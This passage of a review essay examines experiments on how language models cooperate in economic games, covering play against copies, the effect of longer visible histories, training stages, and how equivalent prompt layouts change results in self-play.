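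The lower contributions under the collective instruction are harder to justify. Each point put into the pool becomes 1.6 points for the group, whoever the opponent is and whatever it does. A player who cares only about the group's total should therefore contribute everything, whether the opponent is a copy or a stranger. The one exception is to withhold points for a while to push a free-rider into contributing.

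In a single round, a selfish player has no future cooperation to gain, but it may still have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it does, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) applies this dispute to language models. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of my choice matter. My choice does not cause my copy's choice, so I should defect. Under evidential decision theory, what my choice indicates also matters. If my copy and I reason alike, my cooperating is evidence that it will cooperate too, and mutual cooperation gives me a higher payoff than mutual defection.

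The evidential argument gives a threshold. Let *b* be the probability that the other player switches to contributing if I do. In the two-player version of the public goods game, contributing one more point changes my expected payoff by

−1 + 0.8 + 0.8*b*

which is positive when *b* is above 0.25. With four players it becomes −1 + 0.4 + 3 × 0.4*b*, and *b* has to be above 0.5. Kundu and colleagues derive the general threshold for *n* players and a multiplier *m*:

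*b*\* = (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

A causal reasoner leaves out the term with *b*, however similar the players are, and contributes nothing.

A selfish model that cooperates with a copy in a single round has to assume both that the other player's reasoning is correlated with its own and that this correlation is a reason to cooperate. A shared name does not establish the first assumption, because two copies with different instructions may choose differently. Long and Teplica's prompts did not tell a player what instruction the other had, and the instructions differed in six of the nine combinations.

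Kundu and colleagues tested whether models reason this way. They told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, collecting ten answers per setting. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. The evidential threshold for these payoffs is 50%.

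Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, then went back to always defecting at 100%. In one of its answers at 100%, it reasoned that both players would recognise defection as the dominant choice, so both would defect. The cooperating models also started from the premise that the two players think alike, but concluded that they should cooperate.

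Some of this behavior looks like real calculation. When the researchers raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10–30%. A vague association between "similar" and "friendly" would not predict that shift.

Other results fit the calculation poorly. When the prompt stated how different the players were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher similarity scores even when the prompt attributed the scores to coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about how anyone plays. In a three-player public goods game with the same 50% threshold, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated.

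In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that seven frontier models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, as we would expect if correlation is what matters. A model that cooperates more with an opponent bearing its own name may therefore be inferring something about how that opponent will decide, rather than favouring itself.

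### Humans, other AIs and "AI models like you"

Kim (2025) varied the opponent in a guessing game in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium at 0. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason further.

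Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three prompts that differed only in whether the opponents were "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and collected 50 answers to each. Twenty-three of the models guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans. GPT-4o's median guesses were 22 against humans, 15 against other AIs and 11 against AIs like itself. Claude Sonnet 4's were 20, 9 and 8.

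Kim classifies 21 of the models as self-aware. Their typical median guesses were 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against "AI models like you". Kim stresses that all 21 guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but this is no extra evidence, because models had to do so to be in the group. Changing "other AI models" to "AI models like you", the only change that concerns the model itself, lowered guesses by an average of 1.15 points. Twelve of the models already had a median of 0 against other AIs and could go no lower. Still, each condition used only one wording, so a gap this small could easily come from the phrase "like you" rather than from any view the model has of itself.

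The large gap between the numbers models choose against humans and against AIs doesn't require self-awareness either. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* quotes a laboratory experiment in which people also chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Anyone who expects AIs to play closer to the equilibrium should choose lower numbers against them. The evidential argument about copies gives no reason to prefer 0 to 50 in the guessing game, because if all the players were exact copies who always picked the same number, they would tie at any number.

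Labels can also change how much a model gives away. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose splits in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The responder was either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model". When the models played for themselves, their offers to a person differed from their offers to an AI by these amounts:

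| Model | Change in share offered, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 |

Offering a person more can be good strategy, because people often reject low offers and a payoff-maximising program would accept almost anything. That could explain why GPT-5 mini offered other AIs only about 7%. It can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI almost the whole sum, far more than any responder would need. Gemma's offers are also hard to defend as strategy. When it advised a human proposer instead of playing for itself, it recommended offering about 40 points less to a person than to an AI. Asking each model to predict the lowest offer each kind of responder would accept would help show which of these differences come from beliefs about the opponent.

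## Past rounds: how much history a model sees and what it says

In a repeated game, a model also reacts to the record of earlier rounds. In the ten-round games that Akata and colleagues ran, GPT-4 refused to cooperate again with a program that had defected once, and it did so under nearly all the changes they made to the labels, cover story and length of the game. Defecting raised GPT-4's score, because defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points a round and cooperating earned 8. GPT-4 earned 90 points in the nine rounds after the program's defection, while a player who always cooperated would have earned 72. When the researchers revealed in advance that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. Other early models were less strict. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Fontana and colleagues (2025) that older models were more forgiving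 than people.

An experimenter can change how many real rounds the model sees, what the records contain, whether the model sees any records, and what information the prompt gives about future rounds. (Laying out the same record as a table or as prose makes only a small difference.) The effect of the number of real rounds is the hardest to isolate, because players who see more rounds also play differently and so create a different record. If cooperation has fallen by round 100, the longer record may have caused the fall directly, or the players may have built up a worse record. Tests with invented, scripted or hidden records partly avoid this problem.

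### Showing more real rounds

*The Memory Curse* directly tests the history limit, the largest number of past rounds a model can see. Copies of one model played each other for 500 rounds, with the limit set to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. Each visible round was one line listing every player's action and the resulting payoff. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and asked the models to reason before choosing. The researchers ran each setting three times with seven open-weight models, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

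The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at once, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2 points, and the other player gets the lower claim minus 2. Claiming 4 against a claim of 5 earns 6 points, whereas matching it earns 5. The same incentive to undercut applies at each lower claim until both players reach 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

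The table shows cooperation rates in percent, first with two visible rounds and then with eighty:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
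| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The falls ranged from 3 points (Mistral) to 85 points (GPT-OSS-120B), both in the trust game. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or more at every limit of two or more. The effect depended heavily on the game. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see at least one round, but it almost stopped cooperating in the other three games.

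A shorter history was not always better, though. Gemma contributed to the public good 8% of the time with no history, 0% with one visible round and 74% with two. Llama 4 Scout almost never claimed 5 in the traveler's dilemma with one visible round, and almost always did with two. Self-play can produce such jumps because the whole game can depend on how it started if players tend to repeat what they saw in the last round.

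A plausible reason for the decline at higher limits is that a defection stays in view for longer. Suppose two players always cooperate when the visible record is clean, and otherwise each cooperate with a probability of 80%. The chance that both cooperate twice in a row, clearing a two-round record, is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Clearing an eighty-round record takes eighty such rounds in a row, and the chance of that is 0.8¹⁶⁰, or practically zero. Real models are not this rigid, but the researchers similarly suggest that one defection provokes another, and that the record of both then stays in the prompt and discourages either player from trying to cooperate again.

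With only three runs per setting, the averages can mislead. GPT-OSS-120B's average in the traveler's dilemma with forty visible rounds was 34%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. This implies that one run stayed mostly cooperative and the other two cooperated little, so no run was close to the average. The paper also reports both 5.2% (standard deviation 0.4 points) and 21.2% (standard deviation 22.3 points) for GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game with eighty rounds, apparently for the same condition. A single unusually cooperative run could explain the difference.

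The general decline is still convincing. Gemma's cooperation in the trust game fell at every step, from 51% with a history limit of two rounds to 32% at ten and 10% at eighty, with standard deviations of 5 points or less. Three runs are enough to detect a change of that size, but not to rank the models or find the history limit at which a model cooperates most. The experiment also used only one wording of each game, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern would remain if the games were reworded.

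### Invented records

The researchers then held the length of the record fixed and changed what it said. In the trust game with eighty visible rounds, they kept the most recent real rounds and replaced all the earlier ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the cooperation rates, in percent, of the five models they tested:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, then 2 real | 40 invented, then 40 real |
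|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 51 | 84 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 29 | 36 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 51 | 97 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 45 | 88 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 38 | 45 | 29 |

Length alone can't explain the collapse, because cooperation rose in all five models when the record had eighty rounds but better contents. All five also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with the two real rounds alone, so the good record itself raised cooperation, beyond any effect of removing bad rounds.

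Part of the invented record's effect came from feedback. The two real rounds in the prompt came from the ongoing game, so once the invented record made the players more cooperative, those rounds showed more cooperation too. Feedback in the other direction may explain why the invented rounds lost most of their effect when forty real rounds followed them, since the players could then build up a long record of real defections.

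A second test, in the traveler's dilemma, mixed invented rounds in which both players claimed 5 with invented rounds in which both claimed 2, in proportions based on the models' own earlier play. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B claimed 5 only 3% of the time, compared with 42% when every invented round was cooperative. Mistral's rate was 29% instead of 52%. Gemma's hardly changed, at 94% instead of 99%, but its results at other settings varied so much between runs that they are hard to interpret. For GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral, the defections in the record seem to have mattered, not just its length or the fact that it was invented.

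### Players with different memories

The researchers also had two copies of the same model play each other, one seeing two past rounds and the other eighty. Both copies played the same game, so different events can't explain a difference in their behaviour. In the trust game, the copy with the shorter record cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 32% of the time with the shorter record and 4% with the longer one.

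However, the two roles in this trust game are not equivalent. If its opponent cooperates, one player gains by defecting (20 points instead of 10), while the other loses by defecting (6 instead of 10). The copy with the shorter record was always Player 1, so the difference between the roles may have widened or narrowed the gap. Swapping the two players' memories would settle this.

The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs, but its results vary more between models. When one copy of a model saw two past rounds and the other two copies saw eighty, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 38% of the time with the short record and 5% with the long one. Mistral's rates were 71% and 49%. The gap was 5 percentage points for Gemma and 1 point for Llama 4 Scout, and Llama 3.3 contributed almost every time with either record.

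*The Memory Curse* describes players with long records as spreading distrust through the group. Mistral's results fit this description, since its overall contributions fell with each additional player who received a long record. Llama 4 Scout's results don't, because its contributions fell only when all three players had long records. It contributed 83% of the time when all three saw two rounds, 90% when two of the three saw eighty, and an average of 46% when all three had long records, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

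### Removing the written reasoning

In another version, the prompt asked models to choose an action without writing out their reasoning first. The paper highlights the game in which written reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most. With eighty rounds visible, for example, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 100% of trust game decisions without written reasoning and in 7% with it. Picking each model's worst game exaggerates the typical effect. Averaged over all 28 combinations, cooperation fell from 77% to 50% between two and eighty visible rounds when the models reasoned in writing, and from 75% to 60% when they didn't. Written reasoning therefore nearly doubled the decline.

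The direction of the effect also varied. When Gemma could see eighty rounds, it contributed to the public good 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it. Some models without reasoning seem to settle on one action, which preserves cooperation only if that action is cooperative.

The results without reasoning at the three-round limit look wrong. Gemma's contribution rate without reasoning was 79% at that limit, close to its 71% with reasoning, and 0% at every other limit. Llama 3.3 and Mistral show similar jumps there, so some of those runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. This would not affect the comparison between two and eighty rounds.

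The researchers also counted words in about 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. As the record grew from two rounds to eighty, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer words associated with cooperation, such as "trust" and "mutual", and slightly fewer defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk". They conclude that models consider future benefits less rather than become more suspicious. But a model about to defect has less reason to write about mutual benefit, so the drop in cooperative words may be a result of the choice to defect rather than its cause.

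### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected texts with plenty of language about long-term gains or signals to other players, regardless of the final choice. When the model could see eighty past rounds, fine-tuning raised cooperation from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

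This shows that training can prevent the decline, but not that looking ahead is the cause. The researchers found that 98% of reasoning in this style ended with a contribution, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It may even have learned to favour the label A0, which is the cooperative action in the printed prompts for the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The traveler's dilemma is better evidence, because A0 there is the lowest claim and cooperating means choosing A3. Something more general than a preference for a label must have carried over to that game, although at some history limits up to a quarter of the runs still fell to low claims.

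A useful control would be a second copy of the model, trained on reasoning that ends in cooperation equally often but never mentions the future. The fine-tuned model cooperated almost all the time, which also made its own record much friendlier. The researchers would have to give it a bad history to find out whether it can tolerate one.

### History effects at three stages of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, examined where in training the effect of a longer record appears. The researchers used seven families of small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family had a base model trained only to continue text, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds. In some runs they saw up to two past rounds, and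 in others up to forty. The researchers varied the payoffs widely and ran each setting five times.

Across the six two-action games, showing models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the further training. Cooperation fell in all seven families at both later stages, but in only two at the base stage. The decline was 6.9 points larger after training on demonstrations than in the base models, though the families differed so much that the 95% interval (about 0.2 to 13.7) only just excludes zero. In the InternLM2 family, the base model had the largest decline of the three versions.

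The paper's title says that post-training amplifies the memory curse, but the comparison with base models is hard to interpret. Three of the seven base models contributed at least 98% of the time in the public goods game with forty visible rounds, whatever the payoffs. Their histories contained almost no defections, so showing more rounds could not reveal many. The trained versions defected more often, so a longer history showed them more defections. Self-play results don't establish whether training changed how the models respond to a history or mainly changed what the history contained.

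More training does not always make the decline larger. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through four later stages of training. In the five games where all players have the same role, cooperation fell by 8 points between two and forty visible rounds for the base model, and by 20 points after training on human preferences. After a further stage that rewarded following instructions, it fell by 11 points, and cooperation with forty visible rounds had risen from 39% to 53%.

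### Final rounds and a 99% chance of another

Liu and colleagues next gave every model the same scripted records and asked for a single choice in round 41. They wrote seven histories. In one, everyone had cooperated; in another, nobody had; in a third, only the model had; and in a fourth, only the other players had. Others switched partway, for example from twenty rounds in which everyone defected to rounds in which everyone cooperated. The model saw the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of these histories, or no record at all, which makes 22 conditions.

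Each record came with one of two instructions about the future. One said that this was the final round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said that later rounds would show the current action, and told the model to maximise its long-run points. Because the second instruction combines these three elements, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the 99% chance.

Telling models that the game might continue had its largest effects in two games, in opposite directions. In one, three players choose how much to extract from a shared resource, and extracting more always benefits the individual but lowers the value of every unit. The instruction raised restraint from 44% to 59%, which makes sense because greedy players risk losing the others' restraint later. In the traveler's dilemma, it lowered the average claim from 53 to 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, even though a player who expects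 more rounds has a better reason to make high claims than a player in the last round. In the public goods game, the instruction made almost no difference on average, with 74% contributing in a final round and 73% when the game might continue.

People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas cooperate more when another round is more likely, at least once they have some experience of the game. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't adjust its choices to the chance of another round or to the last round, and they suggest it may lack long-term planning. Smaller models did respond to statements about the future, but often not in the way the payoffs would justify.

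### Past records in a final round

A final round of the public goods game is a good place to test whether models use the record for strategy, because a player who wants only points has no use for it. In Liu and colleagues' version, each of *n* players has one point to keep or contribute, and *r* is the multiplier. If *k* of the other players contribute, the two choices pay:

keep the point: 1 + (*r*/*n*)*k*

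contribute it: (*r*/*n*)(*k* + 1)

Keeping a point earns a player 1 − *r*/*n* more than contributing it. With *n* = 3 players and a multiplier of *r* = 2.2, a contributed point returns about 0.73, so the contributor loses about 0.27 points. This difference does not depend on *k*, the number of other contributors. The record can help a player guess *k*, but *k* does not change which choice earns more. In a final round, no later reward can make up for the loss from contributing.

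Liu and colleagues tested this with real records saved from earlier games. They either showed a record or hid it, and combined each version with each instruction about the future. Only the two trained versions of each family took part, and they gave a reason before choosing. The table shows how often they contributed:

| Instruction | Training so far | Record hidden | Record shown | Change in points |
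|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final round | Demonstrations | 51.5% | 35.8% | −15.7 |
| Final round | Preferences or rewards | 46.6% | 34.6% | −12.0 |
| 99% chance of another | Demonstrations | 58.2% | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| 99% chance of another | Preferences or rewards | 63.4% | 41.4% | −22.0 |

The models contributed in a third to a half of final rounds, so many of them were not simply maximising points. On average, they contributed less when they saw the record. These final-round averages are uncertain because the standard deviation between families was 22 percentage points for the models trained on demonstrations and 32 for the others, larger than the average effects. Each family's rate comes from more than 8,000 answers, so sampling noise can't explain that spread. Some families must have changed their final-round choices strongly in response to the record, while others reacted weakly or in the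 opposite direction.

Hiding the record also shortens the prompt, so part of the difference could come from length. A better comparison would replace the real record with an invented cooperative one of equal length, as *The Memory Curse* did, while still telling the model that this is the final round.

### Inference, imitation or retaliation

A model might cooperate less after seeing defections for three reasons. It might infer that its partner will probably defect again. It might continue the pattern in the text. Or it might retaliate, accepting a lower payoff to avoid rewarding a partner who defected.

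Inference explains well why GPT-4 forgave a defection after reading that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, since one defection is then weaker evidence of what that player will do next. But GPT-4 also refused to forgive when it knew that the program would cooperate in every later round, which looks more like ordinary exploitation than a pessimistic guess. In the final round of a public goods game, a player who wants only points has no reason to change its choice based on a guess about the others. A model could still do so because it misunderstands the game, or because it prefers to contribute only when others do, as many people seem to.

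Some of the written reasoning in *The Memory Curse* suggests that models imitate the record. By round 500 of a public goods game with eighty visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's "reasoning" was a copy of the record's last line, followed by the same action. Imitation would also explain why long runs of invented cooperation worked so well. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, might be expected to imitate most, but a longer record affected them least on average. This is weak evidence against imitation, because a model that nearly always cooperates has only cooperation in its record to copy.

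Retaliation could explain why the record still had some effect after a final round was announced, since a reason to retaliate would remain in a known last round. The word counts give this explanation little support, because defensive language did not become more common as records grew longer. However, retaliation could influence a model's choices without being mentioned in its output.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models, including two from Google's Gemini 3 family. Players either met the same partner repeatedly or met a new partner each round and saw that partner's past record. They cooperated much less when partners changed. This suggests that models' choices depend on whose record they are reading, which is hard to explain by imitation alone. But changing partners also weakens the incentive to cooperate and makes the record more complicated to interpret.

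One scripted record could separate the three explanations. Suppose the record shows that the model always cooperated and its partner always defected. The table gives the expected change in cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, compared with an equally long record of unrelated events:

| Current situation | Inference | Imitation of its own past choices | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
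| Same partner, more rounds likely | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Same partner, final round | No change | Higher | Lower |
| New partner, final round | No change | Higher | No change |

The reverse record, in which the model defected and its partner cooperated, would be a check, since imitation then predicts less cooperation in all three situations. The experimenter should also relabel the actions for the current round, so that a model could still copy the kind of action but no longer the label.

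A game in which the others' choices affect the best response would test inference more directly. In Liu and colleagues' assurance game, a player can take a safe 3 points or join a project that pays slightly more if enough others join and nothing if they don't. Knowing that the others usually join therefore helps a player choose, even in the final round. If a model uses the record only to infer what the others will do, the record should affect its final-round choice in the assurance game but not in the public goods game.

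It would also help to measure the model's expectations separately from its choices. Akata and colleagues did this in a coordination game against a program that alternated between two options. From round 5, GPT-4 correctly predicted the program's next move but kept choosing its own preferred option, so a poor choice does not prove a poor prediction. When they asked for the prediction just before the choice, GPT-4 began to alternate too, so the question can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Experimenters should therefore ask for the prediction in a separate request or, if they have access to the model's internals, look for traces of it there.

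Liu and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. Their scripts include the record in which only the model cooperated, with both the final-round and the continuing instruction, but the paper reports only averages over all 22 conditions. Separate results for each script would fill in the first two rows of the table, and only the version with a new partner would need new data.

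## Equivalent prompt formats and how repeated play enlarges their effects

Because players react to earlier rounds, a small difference at the start of a game can become a large one by the end. Ye and colleagues studied this with differences that shouldn't matter, such as whether a persona is written as a paragraph or a list. They ran each condition of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each of four models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The same team had used this game and these models in an earlier position paper, and the new paper adds a measure of how self-play changes the size of an effect.

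### One persona in three layouts

The persona is a strategic player who wants a high long-term payoff and looks for weaknesses in the opponent. These excerpts show how closely the paragraph and the list match:

| Paragraph | List |
|---|---|
| "a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" |
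| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage while staying competitive" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage"; "Stay strategic and competitive" |

A third version put the four phrases from the list into a table, with the labels "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style". In self-play, both copies of the model received the same version.

GPT-5.2, which cooperated in 98.2% of decisions with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, cooperated in about 97% with the table. The next table shows how much cooperation changed between versions, in percentage points:

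| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | List to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The list also served the persona's own goal badly. GPT-5.2's average payoff fell from nearly 3 points a round to about 1.5.

The versions may differ slightly in meaning, because the paragraph mentions staying competitive in passing, while the list makes it a separate command. This could explain Gemini's results, since its cooperation was equally low with the list and the table, which share their phrases. It can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because GPT-5.2 still cooperated almost all the time with the table, which contains the same command. The list and the table differ only in labels and layout, though the label "Style" may make competitiveness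 sound like a manner of playing instead of an aim.

Ye and colleagues tested one persona with one wording per layout, so these results don't show that lists make models less cooperative in general. To measure the effect of layout itself, they would need to test many personas, each written in all three layouts.

### Game wording and the layout of the history

Ye and colleagues also kept the persona as a paragraph and changed how the prompt described the game. The canonical version used the standard terms, the moral version offered a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other player, and the risk version called cooperation safer and defection riskier. In a separate test they showed the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest differences in self-play, in percentage points, were:

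| Model | Persona layout | Game wording | History layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Changing the history layout made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's difference was larger, at 13.8 points, but it is weak evidence because the estimate was noisy and was the largest of six comparisons. Changing the game wording made a significant difference for every model except Gemini.

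GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more often with the moral wording than with the canonical wording. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the canonical wording. Yet it cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment, with the same paragraph persona and the same payoffs. The reason may be a difference in the published prompts. The canonical wording tells the player to maximise its total points, while the basic template asks for "a reasonable action". If so, a difference that nobody set out to test changed cooperation by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the moral wording did.

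### How self-play enlarges a difference

To find out what self-play adds, Ye and colleagues compared it with games against their four fixed opponents. For each opponent they calculated how much the model's cooperation rate changed between two versions of the persona, ignored the direction of the change, and averaged the four results. They then subtracted this average from the size of the change in self-play:

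gap = change in self-play − average change against fixed opponents

Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.271 on average against the fixed opponents and by 0.752 in self-play. The effect was 0.481 larger in self-play, with a 95% interval from 0.327 to 0.622.

Suppose two copies have cooperated for two rounds, and one defects in round 3, perhaps because the list made defecting slightly more likely. The program adds the defection to both players' histories. In round 4, the other copy responds to this defection by defecting. That defection is also added to the histories and may lead the first copy to defect again. Each new defection makes the record worse for both players, although the persona had only a small direct effect on either of them.

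An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that until someone defects, a player defects by chance in 1% of rounds with one persona and 10% with another, and that after any defection both players defect for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds of self-play, the average cooperation rates are about 91% and 42%. Against a program that always cooperates, the player has no defections to answer, so if it also ignores its own past defections, it cooperates 99% or 90% of the time. The gap between the personas is therefore about 49 percentage points in self-play, compared with 9 against the program.

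GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation reasonably well. The 95% interval for its drop of 75 points runs from 62 to 88, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across the 30 pairs of runs. Nearly all the games with the paragraph must have been cooperative, so most of that spread came from games with the list. With an average cooperation rate of 23%, a spread this wide means that a few of those games stayed largely cooperative while most collapsed into defection. The average payoffs also imply that the two copies given the list made different choices in fewer than 10% of rounds, compared with about 35% if each had cooperated independently 23% of the time. But two copies with identical prompts might also defect together from the first round, without any feedback between them.

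### When self-play shrinks a difference

Self-play did not enlarge every effect. The table shows the average change against fixed opponents, the change in self-play and the gap between them:

| Model | Versions compared | Fixed opponents | Self-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Paragraph and list | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Paragraph and list | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 |
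| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Paragraph and list | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Paragraph and list | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5.2 | Paragraph and table | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Paragraph and table | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Paragraph and table | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Paragraph and table | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

DeepSeek's response to the list was smaller in self-play than against the fixed opponents. Feedback can also shrink a difference in this way. If both versions of a persona lead the pair into the same steady pattern, whether cooperation or defection, a difference that appears against other opponents disappears in self-play.

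GPT-5.2's response to the table is harder to explain by feedback. In the earlier paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph when it played the program that always cooperates. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round, including the first, with the table. Yet in the later paper's self-play games, it cooperated about 97% of the time with the table. Even if all those defections came in round 1, it would have cooperated in about 70% of first rounds.

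Round 1 has no history, so feedback can't account for this. The likely cause is how the two prompts described the opponent. Against a program, the prompt described an opponent with an unknown fixed policy, which is an obvious target for a persona that looks for patterns to exploit. In self-play, it described another model with the same instructions, and a model may reasonably choose as if that player will make the same choice. The gap includes the effects of both this description and feedback, so some of the 0.481 for the list may come from the description.

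Describing the opponent in the same neutral way in both set-ups would remove the problem. Researchers could also compare the set-ups in round 1 alone and subtract that difference from the gaps in later rounds. The average also depends on the choice of fixed opponents. Of the four, only tit-for-tat responds to the model's choices, so most of the average comes from games against opponents that could never start a cycle of retaliation.

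### Answers that the program can't read

The history can also include defections the model didn't choose, because Ye and colleagues counted any answer still unreadable after one retry as a defection. In the earlier paper, they call this a conservative choice that avoids throwing away whole games. It isn't conservative when the outcome of interest is cooperation, because it biases the results toward defection.

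The program recorded whether each answer was readable, but neither paper reports how often answers failed. If the model's own choices had stayed the same and neither player had reacted to the failures, about 77% of the answers with the list would have had to be unreadable to lower cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. That is very unlikely for a model like GPT-5.2. If the players did react, far fewer failures could cause the same drop, because both players would see each one as a real defection. The result of the invented example above is the same whether the 10% of defections are choices or misread answers.

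The list is unlikely to have caused many more failures than the table, since the request for JSON was the same and a table is no easier to answer in JSON than a list. Unreadable answers are therefore probably not the main cause of the drop, but only the failure rates for each condition could confirm this. They should be easy to calculate from the team's published code and data.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments and found that only four reported the share of invalid answers. Experimenters usually discard these answers and keep asking until they have enough valid ones. This avoids false defections, but if a model refuses to answer mainly when it would otherwise act selfishly, the remaining answers will make it look too generous. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of invalid answers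 regardless of how experimenters handle them.

### Open answers and multiple choice

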